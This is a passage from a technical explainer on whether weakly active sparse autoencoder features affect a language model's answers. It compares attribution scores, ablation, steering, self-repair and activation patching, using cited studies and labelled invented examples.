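| Feature | Rank by activation on the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Los Angeles Lakers | 70th |
| California | 97th |
| Los Angeles (active mainly on phone numbers and web addresses) | 162nd |

Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution scores were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features.

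These low ranks don't mean that the activations were weak. The prompt has more than a dozen tokens, with an average of up to 300 active features on each, so well over a thousand features may have been active on the prompt. The ranks also compare features with one another rather than with their own maximums, so the California feature may have been near the top of its own range. And if the ranking averaged activations over the whole prompt, as the one for the prompt about John did, a feature that was strongly active on a single word would rank below one that was moderately active throughout. The result shows that a feature can matter more than others that are far more active on the same prompt, but it provides little evidence about features at 3 per cent of their maximum.

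A second prompt, about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, tested whether the features were specific to the question. The expected completion was "Boston", for the Boston Celtics. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as they should, since the state is irrelevant to this question. They may have been less active on the new prompt, or the new answer may have been less sensitive to them, and the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

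On the prompt about John, the ranking by activation was less misleading. Apart from several features that responded to the marker that opens the text, the most active feature also had the highest attribution for "sad" over "happy". But the next two responded to wording, one to "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and the other to the word "alone". The two features with the largest effects, for sadness and the wish for solitude, represent John's situation. Templeton and colleagues read these two features as a sign that Sonnet had partly determined a sentiment by the middle layer, but that later layers would still process what John had said.

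Across all the active features on the John and Sacramento prompts, the effect of ablation had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activation. Two prompts are a small sample, and Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant case "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, they mostly found features for the wording of the input or for the output token with the same methods, without any interesting steps in between. They suspect that the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer, the only one they examined.

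Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ran a larger test of the gradient estimate in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and working out who received an object in a story. They set one feature at a time to zero at every token but the first and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. When this ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. The predicted sizes had a correlation with the measured effects of 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. Researchers can therefore use attribution scores to choose which weak features to ablate, but should be more cautious about reporting a score as the size of the effect.

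### Do the largest activations matter most?

Templeton and colleagues also write that the activations with the most impact on behaviour "are the largest ones". They offer this as reassurance that features are most specific when they most affect behaviour. The claim about impact seems to contradict their own correlation of 0.12.

The statement about large activations makes most sense as a comparison of one feature at different strengths, while the Kobe Bryant ranking compares different features on one prompt. If the sensitivity stays the same, raising feature A from 2 to 20 makes its effect ten times as large. But sensitivities can differ between features far more than activations do, which is why feature B has a larger effect at 1.5 than feature A has at 20.

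Bricken and colleagues had made the same claim about large activations roughly eight months earlier, and they had a good argument for it in their one-layer transformer. The features they studied affected the logits only through multiplication by fixed matrices, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, so a feature's sensitivity was practically the same on every prompt and its effect grew in proportion to its activation. They checked this by removing their Arabic script feature from texts where its activation was near the top of its range and from others where it was about half as active. Removal made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters in both groups, and more so where the feature had been more active.

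In a footnote, they concede that the claim lacks "a watertight argument" in larger models, where it rests on conjectures and rules of thumb, such as the idea that much of the signal in a transformer travels along nearly linear paths. They add that, by continuity, the claim must hold for sufficiently small activations. Near zero, the output changes almost linearly with the activation, so doubling a tiny activation roughly doubles its effect (unless the slope there is zero). But nobody knows in advance how far this linear range extends, and it describes only one feature on one prompt.

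In a deep network, a feature's sensitivity changes from prompt to prompt because later layers also respond to everything else in the stream. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.02 on one prompt, and an activation of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.9 on another. Its effect is 0.2 on the first prompt and 0.9 on the second, so it has more effect where it is less active. Averaging activation and sensitivity separately hides this. The product of the two means, 5.5 × 0.46 = 2.53, is more than four times the true mean effect of 0.55.

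The difference between the two figures is the covariance of activation and sensitivity, which Guo and colleagues measured. They compared only prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, which should have made the sensitivities more similar. The covariance was still larger than the product of the means for 17 per cent of the features tested on Llama and 52 per cent on GPT-2, with the Gemma models in between. Including it reversed the sign of the estimated effect for 4 to 26 per cent of features, depending on the model. It is therefore unsafe to assume, even for a single feature in a deep model, that the feature matters more on prompts where it is more active.

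Guo and colleagues also give an example of two features on one prompt. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting one feature to zero barely changed this probability. Setting a second, less active feature to zero raised it to 0.403, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long, so the second feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. They picked this example after seeing their results, by a rule that required such a contrast, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

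### What steering at high strength leaves out

Researchers often support a feature's name by steering. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. With the transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum, it mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. These results are good evidence that both features are related to bridges. They don't show what the transit feature does on a prompt where its activation is 3 per cent of its maximum, because the steered value is about 167 times that activation.

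The table shows three invented features, each with an activation of 1 on the prompt and a maximum of 20. Each entry is the change in the margin from its value when the feature is at zero.

| Activation | Proportional response | Response with a threshold | Response that levels off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (on the prompt) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 20 (the maximum) | 0.8 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 100 (steering) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

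Steering at 100 gives the same result for all three features, but at the activation that actually occurred, one has almost no effect, one has none, and one contributes enough to reverse a close decision. Thresholds and levelling off are both plausible in a transformer because a later neuron may stay at zero until its input is large enough, and an attention head that already gives a token all its weight cannot give it more.

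Besides changing a feature's strength, steering acts at every token, including those where the feature would normally be inactive. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they usually needed values outside the feature's observed range because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features tend to be active together in ordinary text. If they are right, a feature steered to ten times its maximum substitutes for a group of features at normal strength. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

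A dose-response test would measure the output at several feature strengths instead of one. The researcher would take prompts on which the feature is naturally weak and set it to zero, half its actual value, its actual value, twice that value, and so on up to its maximum. Comparing the outputs at zero and at the actual value is an ordinary ablation. The other settings show whether the weak activation lies on a steep part of the dose-response curve, where a slightly different wording of the prompt could change the output a lot, or on a flat part, where even a much stronger activation would not have changed it.

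Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they added and subtracted feature directions in the stream at the last token of the prompt, at several strengths. For very small steps, the attribution score matched the measured response almost exactly, but these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a per cent. For steps as large as a feature's maximum activation, the response differed from the estimate by more than half in 4 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this rose to 65 to 74 per cent of cases.

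The ranking of features also changed with steering strength. In each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues looked for the feature with the largest response per unit of steering. With steps of one standard deviation of the feature's usual variation, this was also the feature with the highest attribution in all 28 combinations. The same feature ranked first on both measures in 16 combinations with steps of one maximum activation, and in only 5 with steps of five times the maximum, compared with about 3 expected by chance. So the feature that steers a model most effectively at high strength is usually not the one to which the answer was most sensitive. However, the researchers added these steps to whatever activation was already present and did not select prompts where the features were weak, so the response curve for naturally weak activations remains to be measured.

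### Features that respond to inputs and features that act on outputs

The attribution formula multiplies a feature's activation fᵢ, which depends on the encoder row eᵢ, by its sensitivity g · dᵢ, which depends on the decoder direction dᵢ and the later layers of the network. Training optimises the SAE to reconstruct the stream and doesn't measure how a feature affects the output. So some features respond clearly to the text but have little effect on the output, and others may have a clear effect without responding to anything a reader would recognise.

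Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, separately examine what activates a feature and what it promotes, using only the weights of the SAE and the model. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the vectors the model assigns to input tokens to find the tokens most likely to activate it. They also multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits to find the tokens it promotes directly. One Gemma feature, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

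On the output side, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent set of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. On the input side, many early features matched particular input tokens, but hardly any did after the first third of the network. The shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but the output-side trend across layers barely changed when they varied them. An SAE's layer is therefore a rough guide to what a weak activation might be doing. In Llama, a weak activation is more likely to reflect a word in the prompt if it occurs in an early layer, and to slightly influence the next word if it occurs in a late one.

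Liu and Deng then tested the output side by ablation. For each of 100 token-promoting features per layer, they took the text that activated it most, set the feature to zero and recorded the change in the logit of the token it should promote most. As a control, they removed a feature of the other kind that was active at the same position and contributed a vector of the same length. Across 16 sets of tests, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the token-promoting features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Since the vectors had equal lengths, activation strength cannot explain the difference.

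This comparison somewhat favours the token-promoting features, because it measured the logit they were expected to change. The controls may have affected other tokens, or attention. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to without aligning with any word. The test also used each feature at its strongest. If the effects shrank in proportion, the typical changes of 0.8 to 7.1 would fall to between about 0.02 and 0.2 at 3 per cent of the maximum. The direct effect of such a weak activation on a logit would change the answer only when the leading tokens were nearly tied. It could have a larger effect only if later layers amplified it.

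Features that act on outputs can be hard to recognise from the texts that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, and these contexts have no simple description based on the text so far. Someone who checked the label "reputation" against those texts might find no pattern in what activates the feature, even though a weak activation could be making a reputation word slightly more likely to come next.

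The paper introduces intervention scoring to evaluate descriptions of such features. The model writes one continuation normally and another while the researchers intervene on the feature. A second language model estimates the probability of the proposed description given each text. The score is the average increase in the description's log-probability from the normal text to the altered one. A high score means the change in the output was easy to recognise from the description.

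A strong enough intervention can force the model into the same output every time, which makes its effect trivially easy to describe. The paper therefore compares features at a fixed strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities rather than by the feature's activation. Because every intervention is set to produce the same size of shift, the comparison can't show how much each feature affects the output at its natural activation.

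On average, features were slightly easier to describe by their effects when a description of their activating texts was worse at predicting the tokens on which they were active. An analyst who discards every weakly active feature without a convincing label may therefore discard some that affect the answer.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a feature drives a behaviour because its activation rises and falls with it. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, two quantities in a network always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect. Ordinary prompts can never reveal this, because the two quantities are equal on all of them. Measuring how the network responds to a change, with a gradient or an intervention, reveals it immediately.

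In real models, Guo and colleagues fitted a simple linear predictor of the answer's log-probability to each feature's direction and selected the features with the largest coefficients. Those coefficients overstated the effect of a small steering step by a factor of roughly 130 to 400. For single-feature ablations, such predictors got the direction of the change right in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases, which is worse than chance. This was mainly because they used the stream only at the last token, so they predicted no change for features that were active earlier in the prompt, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

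They cite several earlier studies, including Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features* (2025), as finding that evidence from activations and evidence from outputs rarely agree. In their own final comparison, they chose sets of up to ten features by different methods and removed each set on new prompts. Removing the sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than removing those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. In 23 of the 28, attribution also did better than the statistical importance test that had supplied many of their candidate features, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out a tie.

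## What removing a feature shows

Ablation is the standard test of whether a feature affected an answer, because it measures the change in output that an attribution score only estimates. The result depends on what replaces the feature and on whether other parts of the network can produce the same effect.

### The procedure step by step

To ablate feature i at one token, a researcher takes these steps:

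1. Run the model on the prompt and record the margin.
2. Pass the residual-stream vector x at that token through the SAE's encoder to get the activation fᵢ.
3. Subtract the feature's vector, leaving x − fᵢdᵢ.
4. Run the remaining layers on the changed vector and record the new margin.
5. Subtract the new margin from the old one to get the feature's contribution.

The researcher removes a set of features by subtracting the sum of their vectors, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does in a study of True/False judgements.

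Some researchers set the feature to zero inside the SAE instead, decode the result and put the reconstruction into the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes this version and adds the original reconstruction error back at the end, which makes the two procedures identical:

(x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) + ε = x − fᵢdᵢ

Leaving out the reconstruction error ε would remove much more than the feature, and this could easily hide the effect of one weak activation. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, ε accounts for up to 35 per cent of the variance.

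The researcher also has to choose the margin. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, asked the model Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word. They compared the logit of the correct letter with the average logit of the other 25, so their results don't depend on the choice of a single incorrect letter.

### What to put in the feature's place

Subtracting fᵢdᵢ sets the feature's activation to zero. The usual alternatives are to replace the activation with its mean over some collection of texts (mean ablation) or with its value on a different text (resample ablation).

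Mean ablation can strengthen a weakly active feature instead of removing it. Suppose a feature's activation is 0.5 on the prompt but averages 4 on other prompts for the same task. Replacing 0.5 with 4 makes the feature eight times as strong, which is closer to steering than to removal. If the average comes from general web text, where the feature is nearly always inactive, it may be 0.02, and mean ablation is then almost the same as zero ablation.

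Each of the three replacements can put the network into a state it never normally enters. Zero is an ordinary value for most SAE features, but not for one that is active on nearly every token. A feature that is always at either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, a value it never takes. A resampled value occurred on another input, but alongside different features. For example, a value of 12 for a "California" feature is normal in a text about Los Angeles but may never occur in a cricket report.

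Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the replacement matters by removing a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Replacement value | Accuracy on the next token |
| --- | --- |
| None (intact model) | 60% |
| The neuron's most common value | 51% |
| Its mean | 50% |
| Zero | 48% |
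| Its value on random text | 18–27% |

The choice of neurons did not depend on the replacement, so the large gap between the last row and the others comes from the replacement values. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute it to noise that takes the residual stream outside its usual range. Their random texts were strings of characters, random tokens and generated passages, which is harsher than the usual resampling from similar prompts. The ranking of the replacements also varied. In the model RoBERTa, with 90 per cent of the neurons removed, setting them to zero did the least damage.

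Even zero ablation is not one fixed intervention. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If a component has the value a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, then replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of a and a′, and Δ = a′ − a. A dose of 1 leaves the component alone, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. Applied to three invented features, zero ablation gives very different doses:

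| Value on the prompt | Value on the partner | Dose from zero ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −9 |

The feature in the last row is weak on both prompts and barely differs between them. Setting it to zero changes its activation by five times the difference between the prompts. If the answer then changes, the feature's presence mattered, but the small difference in its activation may play no part in why the two prompts get different answers. Activation patching tests the effect of that difference directly.

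### What a positive result supports

If removing a feature lowers the margin, the feature was contributing to it on this prompt, given everything else in the stream. This doesn't show that the feature could have produced the answer alone.

Removing anything from a network may do some damage, so a removal experiment needs a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested sets of features that seemed important for tasks a model learns from examples in the prompt. Removing each set lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and sparse autoencoder design. As a control, the researchers removed random sets of the same size whose features were active about as often and as strongly. Removing the selected sets did more damage than these controls would predict.

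The most direct evidence about weak activations comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied features that respond to a single word, subtracted each one wherever it was active, and measured the logit of that word. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, this lowered the logit significantly more than subtracting control features did in 178 of 208 layers. For Gemma-2-2B, they also sorted the comparisons by activation strength. Even in the weakest quarter, subtracting single-word features tended to lower the logit more than subtracting equally active controls. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the single-word feature always had the larger effect, the scores were 0.27 to 0.43 in the weakest quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest.

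So low activation does not rule out an effect. But these features are about the simplest that an SAE contains, and they were sorted into quarters by comparing their activations with one another, not with each feature's own maximum. The effects were also small. With one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter.

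Even when removing a feature changes the output, the feature's name may not describe the part responsible. When Chanin and colleagues asked a model for the first letter of "short", a feature for that word had absorbed the feature for words starting with S. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. The researchers then removed the small part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S" (an overlap of 0.12) and ablated what remained. This no longer had a significant effect, so the part that mattered was the one pointing towards "starts with S", which the feature's name doesn't mention.

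Removing the same feature can also have different effects on differently worded prompts. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, on a much-studied task called indirect object identification. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". He trained an SAE on such sentences and found features for individual names. Removing a name's feature lowered that name's margin over the other name by 0.67 on average and had little effect on prompts with other answers. When he reworded the sentence, the features stayed almost as active, but the average effect of removing them in that comparison fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and the effect for the name "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

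The effect of removing a feature may depend on the SAE as much as on the model. Cho and colleagues matched features for the same word in two SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Removing the feature for "al" lowered the logit by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme problem in models where a few enormous values put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many combinations of features, and different training runs produce different ones. On average, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. In such a model, a feature's high ablation rank may be weak evidence that it represents a concept the network uses.

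### When removing one feature changes nothing

A null result is harder to interpret. The simplest reason to distrust it is redundancy. Take two features with activations a and b, and suppose that the margin is

min(2, a + b) − 1

so that later layers add the two together but ignore anything above 2. With a = b = 2, the margins are:

| Features present | a + b | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 4 | 1 |
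| Either one alone | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |

Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both reverses the answer. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither had any effect. Attribution scores would also show no effect, because the gradient of the margin is zero where a + b = 4.

Now let b be weak, at 0.3, with a still at 2. Removing b has no effect, removing a lowers the margin to −0.7, and removing both lowers it to −1. So b adds nothing to the margin while a is present, and 0.3 once a is removed. The null result from removing b fairly describes what b did on this prompt, but it wouldn't hold on a prompt where a was missing.

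Removing features one at a time can miss many small contributions, even when none of them is redundant. If sixteen features each add 0.1 to a margin of 1.2, removing one lowers the margin to 1.1, and the answer goes from 3.3 times as likely as its rival to 3.0 times as likely. A researcher who checks only whether the answer changes will get sixteen negative results. Removing all sixteen features lowers the margin to −0.4, and the rival wins. At least thirteen must be removed to reverse the answer, and any thirteen will do, so no particular feature can be called the reason for it.

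In this example, the sixteen separate effects of 0.1 add up to the correct total of 1.6. In the redundancy example, the separate effects add up to 0, but the joint effect is 2. Finding redundancy like this requires removing features together, and a token with 300 active features has 44,850 pairs to test, plus any larger groups.

The combined effect of many weak features also depends on whether their individual effects point the same way. If 250 features each move the margin by 0.01 in the same direction, together they move it by 2.5. If each is equally likely to raise or lower it, independently of the rest, they typically move it by a total of about 0.16. Many faint traces of one real concept might add up as in the first case, while spillover from unrelated concepts might mostly cancel out as in the second.

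Munigety removed fifteen name features at once. The average margin fell only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name on 98 per cent of prompts. He concludes that the network has redundant ways of doing the task, but the evidence is weak. The ten features he lists each belong to a different name, so most of the removed features had little to do with any given prompt. The margin was also so wide that losing a contribution of 0.67 would seldom change the answer.

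A null result can also come from testing in the wrong place. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating features at the word had little effect on the answer after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention had already copied the information about the word's first letter to the end of the prompt. A feature may also affect the answer through two routes that cancel out, and a single measurement at the output cannot detect this.

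### Self-repair

In the redundancy example, the remaining feature stays the same after the ablation, but in real networks, later components often change their output and make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Wang and colleagues described the first known case in 2022, in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three attention heads, the "name movers", copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing them changes a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

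*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the compensation (self-repair) in this circuit to two heads that normally lower the logit of a name that earlier heads are promoting. When the name movers are removed, there is less to suppress, so these two heads lower the correct name's logit less.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair between whole layers. After they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

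Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after ablating individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later layers, with the change in that logit after ablation. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes raised the logit.

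Possibly 30 per cent of the repair involved no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

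Suppose a logit is 15, removing a feature cuts its direct effect from 0.5 to zero, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent rescaling hides more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rescaling affects margins much less. It multiplies a margin by the same 1.02, which adds only 0.02 to a margin of 1 and never changes which token is ahead.

Later work has separated the other causes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from heads and MLPs outside the group that suppresses copying. Some repair also occurred in the smaller Pythia-410M when the researchers coarsely rounded the heads' weights instead of removing the heads, so self-repair is not just an artefact of setting components to zero.

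Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are counterweights, not repair mechanisms. A counterweight always opposes a signal, but opposes it less when the signal weakens. This difference matters for explanations. Suppose a component adds 2 to the margin in each of two networks. In the first, a counterweight subtracts 1.2 when the component is at full strength. In the second, a backup adds 1.2 only when the component is missing.

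| | Normal margin | Margin without the component | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterweight | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Backup | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Ablation gives 0.8 in both the counterweight case and the backup case. This accurately measures the component's net contribution to the answer when there is a counterweight, but understates it by more than half when there is a backup, because the component then supplied the entire margin of 2 in the normal run.

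Weakening a feature by varying amounts can distinguish a counterweight from a backup, because a counterweight should respond in proportion and a backup should not respond until some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the one or two neurons that carried most of a True/False judgement in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 directions in later layers, 68 responded along a reliable straight line, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted the response at strengths left out of the fit, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the direction's range. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. However, the main experiment covers one task at one position, and the researchers picked directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so backups may well exist elsewhere.

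Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, with the main components present and with them removed, and look for an increase. In the redundancy example, removing b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 2 once a is gone. On GPT-2 small, this method separated the known backup heads from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. However, the method requires knowing which components to remove. Removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40.

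These experiments removed heads, layers and neurons, not weakly active SAE features. A component that offsets changes in proportion to their size would cancel the same share of a small change as of a large one, but a backup component that responds only above a threshold might not respond to the loss of a weak feature. For weak features, ordinary redundancy probably causes misleading null results more often than either kind of compensation does.

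### Deleting weak activations in bulk

Weak features may have a measurable effect only in combination, so researchers have also tried deleting them all at once. If weak activations were noise that only helps the SAE reconstruct the stream accurately, deleting them should make the reconstruction worse without changing the model's predictions.

An early informal experiment deleted weak feature activations in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small model. Of several ways to choose which activations to delete, a single threshold for all features worked best. It halved the number of active features per token, but it also worsened the reconstruction and raised the next-token loss by about 0.08, equivalent to a drop of roughly 8 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. The weak activations were therefore not pure noise, although the deleted half contributed surprisingly little to the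 predictions.

An average loss does not show how an increase is distributed across tokens. A rise of 0.08 could come from a small rise on every token, or from no change on 98 per cent of tokens and a rise of 4 on the other 2 per cent. A rise of 4 cuts the probability of the correct token to about a fiftieth of its former value. In the second case, an explanation of an answer from that 2 per cent would be badly wrong if it ignored the weak features.

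Another small, informal experiment suggests where such damage might occur. A researcher rebuilt the residual stream from only the k most active features and checked whether an attention head just after it still attended to "Mary" and not to "John", as it normally did. Three features were enough. When the researcher replaced "John" with "Martha", keeping the head's attention on "Mary" took more features.

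A plausible reason is that similar names share their strongest features. In this invented example, the numbers are activations:

| Feature | Mary | John | Martha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biblical name | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Woman's name | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Man's name | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| "Mary" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Martha" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Keeping only the two strongest features for each name leaves "Mary" and "John" easy to tell apart but makes "Mary" and "Martha" identical, because only their weakest features differ. If networks often work like this, weak activations matter most when the competing outputs are similar. The published evidence for this comes from one attention head and a couple of name pairs.

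Tests on larger models have so far measured slightly different things. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) used an SAE on layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, where about 52 features are active per token, and ranked the features by their influence, estimated from gradients. Removing the lowest-ranked features, even half of those active, had a negligible effect on performance, while removing the top-ranked ones had a large effect. But the lowest-ranked features were not necessarily the most weakly active. Munigety ranked features by activation and found that, of about 87 active on a typical prompt, the top twenty explained 95 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 small's activity. But his prompts were all of one kind, and he measured how well the features reconstructed that activity, not how they affected the answer. A better test would remove the most weakly active features of a large model on matched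 prompts, some with a close rival answer and some with a distant one, and compare the changes in the margin.

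## What activation patching shows

Ablation compares a model's answer with the answer it gives when a feature is missing. Someone who asks why a model said "Paris" often wants to know, more narrowly, which part of the computation would have been different if the prompt had named a landmark in another city. Activation patching tests this by replacing a feature's value with its value from a run on a second prompt.

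### Two directions with one pair of prompts

A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers who want to explain the answer "Paris" call the Eiffel Tower prompt the clean prompt and the Colosseum prompt the corrupted prompt. The output measure is the margin by which the model favors "Paris" over "Rome".

To patch an SAE feature, a researcher runs the model on both prompts and records the feature's activation each time. Copying the clean value into the corrupted run changes the residual stream from x to

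x + (f_clean − f_corrupted) d

where d is the feature's decoder direction. The prompt is still about the Colosseum, but this one feature has the value it had for the Eiffel Tower. If the margin moves towards "Paris", the clean value was enough, in that setting, to restore some of the clean behaviour.

Copying the corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the model needed the clean value. This is a resample ablation in which the replacement value comes from a closely matched prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this noising, and they call the reverse, copying a clean value into the corrupted run, denoising. They stress that neither result implies the other.

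Researchers often report the first kind of patch as a normalised recovery score:

recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it restored the whole clean margin. For the opposite direction, the share of the difference lost is (m_clean − m_patched) / (m_clean − m_corrupted). With invented margins:

| Run | Margin of "Paris" over "Rome" | Score |
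| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 4 | |
| Corrupted | −2 | |
| Clean value copied into the corrupted run | 1 | recovery 0.5 |
| Corrupted value copied into the clean run | 2.5 | loss 0.25 |

A patch can have a positive recovery score without carrying information about Paris. For example, a patch that only erased the model's preference between the two cities would bring the margin from −2 to 0, for a recovery of 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits separately to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong one's fell. They still trust margins more than the other measures they compare.

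The score also depends on the pair of prompts. A weak feature that moves the margin by 0.1 has a recovery of under 0.02 in the example above, but 0.25 on a pair whose margins differ by 0.4. The raw change in the margin shows whether a high score comes from a large effect or from a small difference between the two prompts' margins.

### When the two directions disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show how the directions come apart. Suppose that parts A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run, and that the output depends on them in one of two ways:

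| Circuit | Clean value of one part copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted value of one part copied into the clean run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| The answer needs either A or B | Restores the answer | No effect |

If a circuit needs both A and B to produce the answer, restoring A alone does not recover the answer because B is still off. In a redundant circuit, where either part is enough, copying in one corrupted value has no effect, and neither does ablating one part.

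In the first circuit, A carries relevant information, but patching it changes nothing because B is missing. This is a counterexample to a common reading of the Eiffel Tower experiment. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability methods to non-experts, gives that reading when it concludes that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere if copying a clean value into the Colosseum run changes nothing.

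Both tests can miss weak features. For example, four features that feed a later neuron might each be at 0.5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the neuron responds only when their sum exceeds 1.8, copying one clean value into the corrupted run does nothing, but copying one corrupted value into the clean run lowers the sum from 2.0 to 1.5 and switches the neuron off. If the threshold is 1.2, neither patch has any effect, even though the four features together determine the neuron's response, because one feature is too little to switch the neuron on and three are enough to keep it on.

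What patching identifies also depends on a feature's position in the network. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Copying corrupted values into the clean run identifies the head, both words and the neuron, while copying clean values into the corrupted run identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value is enough to restore the output because it already contains the result of the earlier steps. Similarly, a late feature that promotes "Paris" could have a recovery score close to 1 without explaining how the model got from the Eiffel Tower to Paris.

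### What the second prompt holds fixed

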